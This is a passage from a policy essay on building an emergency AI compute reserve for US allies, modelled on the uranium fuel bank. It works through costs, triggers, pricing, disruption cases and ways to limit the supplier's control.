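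Two American proposals are closer to ordinary insurance, but they would insure the United States itself. The White House's *National Strategic Computing Reserve Blueprint* (2021) proposed a network of advanced computers for national crises, based on a consortium that had supplied computing time for COVID-19 research. In a letter about "strategic compute", OpenAI argued that the US government should secure now the capacity it will need later, because models improve within months and new compute takes much longer to install. It compared the idea to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the government running more AI, but its point about timing is sound.

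Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, complained that it was distorting the debate about regulation, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also objects to it. These criticisms concern rules and treaties, whereas the case for a backup supply relies on only one similarity, that customers fear losing something they cannot quickly replace. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, raises a concern about fairness that applies more directly. It notes that a "club" of advanced states can deepen inequality between countries, as critics of the nuclear rules have long said. A reserve for American allies would leave out most of the world's poorer countries.

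### Why computing time does not keep

In *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how smaller powers should buy AI from abroad, Leicht raises a practical difficulty: "you can't stockpile AI capability". LEU can be stored in its cylinder for longer than anyone could need it, since uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. Computing time can't be stored, so if an accelerator stands idle on Monday, nobody can use those hours on Tuesday.

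Chips also age, though rents for old ones held up well in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an analysis by the venture capital firm a16z, which found rents 9% to 143% higher than a steady six-year decline would imply. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January. A shortage of newer chips probably explains much of this, so the owner of a reserve should not count on rents staying high. Old chips may also be too slow, or have too little memory, for the models an ally wants to run.

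Chips stored in a warehouse would also need a building, cooling and a great deal of power before an ally could use them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the average American data centre takes two years from approval to first operation. Stored chips could help an ally that already had an empty data hall with power, but few allies have one.

A reserve would therefore probably consist of pre-emptible capacity, meaning machines that do ordinary paid work every day but whose users have agreed to give them up in an emergency. Cloud companies already sell cheap "spot" capacity that they can take back with a few minutes' warning or less. Most of the AAFS is held in a similar way, as part of Westinghouse's working inventory. Writers on nuclear fuel call stocks that exist mainly as an obligation to deliver "virtual reserves", a term that PNNL, an American national laboratory, used in a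 study of the IAEA's possible roles.

Westinghouse can replace the uranium from a later delivery, but a displaced computer user loses the time for good. The White House science office found that emergency computing during the pandemic significantly affected the staff involved and the computers' usual users, according to OODA Loop's *Inspired by COVID-19 HPC Consortium, Cabinet-level National Science and Technology Council’s Blueprint*. A reserve should displace work that can wait, such as research experiments and model training, and should not displace any customer whose hospital or power grid depends on the machines.

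### Seven decisions

The table compares a basic design with the AAFS. The design leaves the final decision with the American government so that the tests can show where that matters.

| Decision | AAFS | Hypothetical compute reserve |
|---|---|---|
| What is reserved | About 230 tonnes of LEU | Time on 10,000 accelerators, a licence for a named model and an older model as fallback |
| Location | Columbia, South Carolina | At least two American data centres, run by different companies |
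| Who may ask | American companies, on behalf of users with "good nonproliferation credentials" | Allied governments on a published list, for services they registered in advance |
| Trigger | Disruption the market cannot address | A registered service loses half its capacity and cannot replace it within 72 hours |
| Deadline | "A reasonable time period" | Decision within 24 hours of the request, machines within another 48 |
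| Price | Market price at delivery | Average rental price over the 90 days before the disruption |
| Who decides | Energy Secretary, with the State Department's agreement | Commerce Secretary |

The reserve has to include a model because an ally can lose its software while keeping its hardware, as happened in the June suspension. A promise of access to a model is also not enough on its own, because the developer needs chips to run the model and may retire it. The older fallback model should already be installed on the reserve's machines, under a licence that does not depend on the newer model.

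An ally could connect to a data centre in another country almost instantly, so distance matters little for most of this work. The ally's data is a bigger obstacle, because moving a hospital system's records after a disaster could take longer than finding the chips, and privacy or defence rules may forbid it. Each government should therefore settle the legal questions in advance and already have encrypted copies of its data and software stored near the reserve.

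American facilities may not be open to allies. In *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*, Sofi (2026) complains that the United States has shut out Australia and Britain, its partners in the AUKUS defence pact. A published list would at least let a government find out early whether it has access. Registering particular services would also limit demand to what a small reserve could meet. A reserve of 10,000 accelerators would have only about a tenth of the number the Carnegie Endowment expects in each of Europe's planned "gigafactories".

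The trigger should depend on whether the ally can get enough accelerators, in a usable location, within three days. It must not use the strictest wording attached to the AAFS, that no supplier anywhere in the world can deliver, because somebody will nearly always have a few accelerators to rent. The trigger does not specify a cause for the loss, so in principle it covers accidents, bankruptcies and government orders.

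Deadlines for deciding on requests have to be much shorter than for uranium. A committee that took three weeks to consider an ally's request would have decided after the June order against Anthropic had ended.

Officials could also rehearse a release, which nobody has done with the AAFS. The White House's domestic scheme shows why a rehearsal is needed, because officials were still seeking help with formal procedures in 2024, three years after the blueprint. IDA, a non-profit that advises the US government, took on that work and published a report on a tabletop exercise. A live drill would be more convincing than a tabletop exercise, and using 10,000 older accelerators for a full day would cost about $660,000 at the October rental price used below.

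### 10,000 accelerators for 90 days

Running 10,000 accelerators around the clock for 90 days gives:

10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million accelerator-hours

The cost depends on the chip and on which price the contract uses. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October figures for Nvidia's H100. An index of transactions at "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, put the price at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. One neocloud, Nebius, raised its price for immediate use to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Nebius charged $8.50 for the newer B200, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put that chip's implied market price at $9.52 in late November.

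| Chip and price | Dollars an hour | 21.6 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| H100, transaction index | 2.74 | $59 million |
| H100, median advertised price | 3.53 | $76 million |
| H100, Nebius | 4.50 | $97 million |
| B200, Nebius | 8.50 | $184 million |
| B200, implied market price | 9.52 | $206 million |

An ally and a supplier could therefore agree to pay "the market price" for H100s and still disagree by $38 million about the amount, so the contract should name the price index. An index of actual rental prices is better than one of advertised prices, which include machines that nobody has agreed to rent at that price.

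The larger cost is keeping the machines ready. A year's use of 10,000 accelerators comes to 87.6 million hours, worth about $240 million at the H100 transaction price. If the machines stood idle, the government would pay nearly all of that every year, saving only some electricity. If ordinary customers used them at a 20% discount in return for accepting the risk of interruption, the yearly cost would be $48 million. The comparison below assumes one 90-day emergency in five years and steady prices.

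| | Idle | Pre-emptible, 20% discount |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of readiness | $240 million | $48 million |
| Ally's payment for 90 days | $59 million | $59 million |
| Net cost to the supplier government over five years | About $1.14 billion | About $230 million |
| Who loses computing time in the emergency | Nobody | Ordinary users, for up to 90 days |

The 20% discount is a guess. Customers might accept a smaller discount if they faced an interruption only once every five years, but those who could not move their work elsewhere would want a larger one. At a 50% discount, keeping the reserve ready would cost $120 million a year, half the cost of leaving the machines idle. The supplier might also have to compensate the users it displaced, particularly if it gave them only a few hours' notice.

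Uranium is far cheaper to keep in reserve than compute. Holding the AAFS, worth roughly $600 million, costs about $30 million a year at 5% interest, and the uranium remains available for later use. A government that held 10,000 H100s idle would spend eight times as much each year and could not recover the unused computing time. This strongly favours pre-emption, provided the contract lets officials remove paying customers.

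### Five disruptions

The design works best when a single supplier to an ally fails, for example when a cloud company that runs a country's hospital software goes bankrupt and its data centres close. In that case, few others are asking for help, the United States has no quarrel with the ally, and 90 days should be long enough to sign a contract with another company. The main danger is that the company holding the reserve could fail too. Nebius borrowed about $775 million in July 2026 against its installed chips and customer contracts, and other neoclouds also carry heavy debts. Lenders might try to seize machines pledged as collateral after a default, so they should agree in writing that the reserve's claim comes first.

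Damage to an ally's own data centre is nearly as easy a case. If a fire or missile destroyed the building, the ally could run its services on the reserve's machines in America from the copies it had stored. But the same attack might also cut the country's international cables, and then the ally couldn't reach the reserve. Ninety days would also be too short to rebuild the data centre. The ally could use that time to rent capacity elsewhere, and it might need to ask for an extension.

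In a worldwide shortage, pre-emption takes every accelerator from another user without adding to the supply, and American companies would have a strong case against giving theirs up. If five allies qualified at once and officials divided the reserve equally, each would get 2,000 accelerators. That might keep some essential services running but would do almost nothing for a whole economy. As with the AAFS, officials would also have to decide in the rules whether American users came first.

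The price formula would also cause trouble in a shortage. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report on figures from the data company Silicon Data, shows H100 rents rising from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. Charging the average price over the previous 90 days would protect allies from a sudden jump, but it would also make the reserve cheaper than the market just when demand for chips was rising, which would give allies a reason to exaggerate their losses. Leicht distinguishes three risks for importers: paying too much, having supply squeezed and being cut off. His remedy for high prices is to let importers switch between sellers, so an emergency reserve should concentrate on supply squeezes and cutoffs.

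A safety suspension is harder to plan for because the supplier may be right to suspend access. Suppose a developer finds that its newest model helps attackers break into computer networks and withdraws it from everyone. More chips would not help the ally, and a guarantee of that model would force the developer to keep supplying something dangerous. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, point out that Mythos 5, the model Europeans were anxious to regain in June, behaved alarmingly in cyber tests a month later. The reserve should therefore supply the older fallback model, unless that has the same fault.

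The June suspension, which left Anthropic's other models available, suggests this could work. In early July the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos but could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). But both companies are American, so a wider order could have stopped both models.

It also matters who decides whether a suspension is really about safety. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. Allies would also benefit from such a process, because without evidence they cannot tell a safety measure from a political one. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process so that governments apply similar standards.

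### Why a cut-off by the supplier defeats the design

The last case begins with an American order to stop serving the ally, perhaps after a quarrel over trade or a war. The ally loses its capacity and cannot replace it within 72 hours, so its request meets the trigger. The request then goes to the Commerce Secretary, whose own department may have issued the order. The reserve adds nothing here, because the government would release it only if it wanted the ally to have the compute, and in that case it could withdraw the order.

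The supplier government can change the list of eligible countries, stop data-centre companies from serving an ally or withdraw permission to export the model. A larger reserve or a shorter deadline would not prevent this. Axios noted that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again even after the June order ended.

A partial exception arises when the government did not mean to cut the ally off. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency gained access to Mythos 5 on 2 June, ten days before the order took it away. Washington probably did not want to weaken NATO's cyber defences. A reserve with exemptions ready for listed allies could have let officials keep the order and restore NATO's access within days, whereas the Commerce Department took two weeks to make its first exceptions. Such a reserve would not protect an ally from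 a deliberately hostile policy.

### Reducing the supplier's control

Moving the machines to the ally's territory, under a local operator, would help most with a sudden cut-off. The Economist calls local data centres insurance against losing processing power. Washington could still stop exports of new chips, spare parts and software updates, and the export rules already let it require authorisation for some chips after delivery. Brookings notes that Noetra, a Japanese project that plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia accelerators, will remain exposed to American jurisdiction. But an American cloud service could stop in an afternoon, and capacity that the ally physically controlled would instead decline over months as equipment failed, which may be enough protection for a 90-day emergency.

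The advantage would disappear if the supplier could switch off the chips remotely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines secure hardware that could enforce agreed rules on AI chips, including an operating licence that other states could refuse to renew. Under the paper's "mutual veto", each group of states could disable much of the others' compute. That might deter an American cut-off, but Washington is unlikely to give a small ally power over American data centres. It is more likely to offer chips that only the United States can disable, and the ally should not build a reserve from them.

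Joint ownership could also limit the supplier's power, but only if the supplier has no veto over releases. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) describes how AI laboratories and cloud companies in several countries pooled their compute for Apertus, an open-source Swiss model. The project shows that owners can share machines when they agree, though it did not test what they would do in a crisis. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want medium-sized economies to train their own leading models together, with data centres in several countries working on the same training run. Members would then decide for themselves when a model was safe to use.

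The partners would still start with little hardware. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute and the European Union 5%. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that sharing machines does not create more of them, and that nobody has demonstrated the newest methods of distributed training at the scale of the largest models. According to Brookings, a serious effort in industrial AI alone would need several hundred billion dollars over several years. A shared emergency reserve would cost far less, and it could begin with chips the members already own.

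Washington might object even to that. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American-led agreement on AI supply chains, which Reuters reported in August 2026. The draft said signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. Before buying chips for a joint reserve, allies would be wise to ask whether the United States considers the reserve such an initiative.

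Automatic release would take the decision away from the Commerce Secretary. The US government could issue any export licences in advance, and the operator would hand over the machines as soon as an independent technical body confirmed the loss. In its study, PNNL doubted that IAEA ownership of uranium was an advantage and thought the agency's simplest tasks were to safeguard a reserve and set the criteria for release. An international body could likewise certify a compute disruption without owning any chips.

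A later American order could still override the contract and the licences, but automatic release would make refusal politically harder. Officials would have to intervene publicly against a named ally, and every other customer would see it, whereas under the basic design they can refuse by letting a deadline pass. If the machines were also on allied soil, the operator might hand them over before an order arrived.

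Binding priority is more useful in a shortage. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) examined using the Defense Production Act to acquire chips for a public cloud. Congress could reserve part of the Act's priority for allied emergencies. The Carnegie Endowment warns that government direction of scarce supplies could misfire because the technology changes so quickly, and it prefers to increase supply. Priority would disappear in a political cut-off, since the government that orders it can cancel it. A priority clause in an ordinary contract would bind the company but not stop the US government from forbidding the sale.

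Open-weight models are the closest equivalent to fuel that a utility already holds in its own store. Once an ally has downloaded one, no foreign government can withdraw it by ordering the developer to close an account. The ally still needs chips to run it, and Leicht warns that open models are usually a generation behind the best. That lag is a serious handicap in cyber defence, where the attacker may have a better model, but it matters less for a hospital or tax office that was already using an older one. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and some governments would not accept them for sensitive work. Leicht suggests that European countries could keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback.

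A developer could also place a copy of its best closed model with the ally. Sastry and colleagues consider sending a jointly developed model's weights to licensed organisations in each participating country, but call secure transfer extremely challenging and warn of theft and misuse. Secure hardware might eventually reduce those risks. The study of hardware guarantees describes a way to share a model that would let the recipient use it privately and prevent the sender from taking it back.

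Such sharing would protect an ally from a political cut-off, but it would also prevent the developer from recalling a model that proved dangerous. The supplier and the ally could reduce that risk by sharing only models that had been in public use for some time without serious trouble. Newer models would stay under the developer's control, and a joint technical panel could review any suspension within a fixed period. The ally would have to accept weaker AI during a dispute in exchange for a model it was sure to keep.
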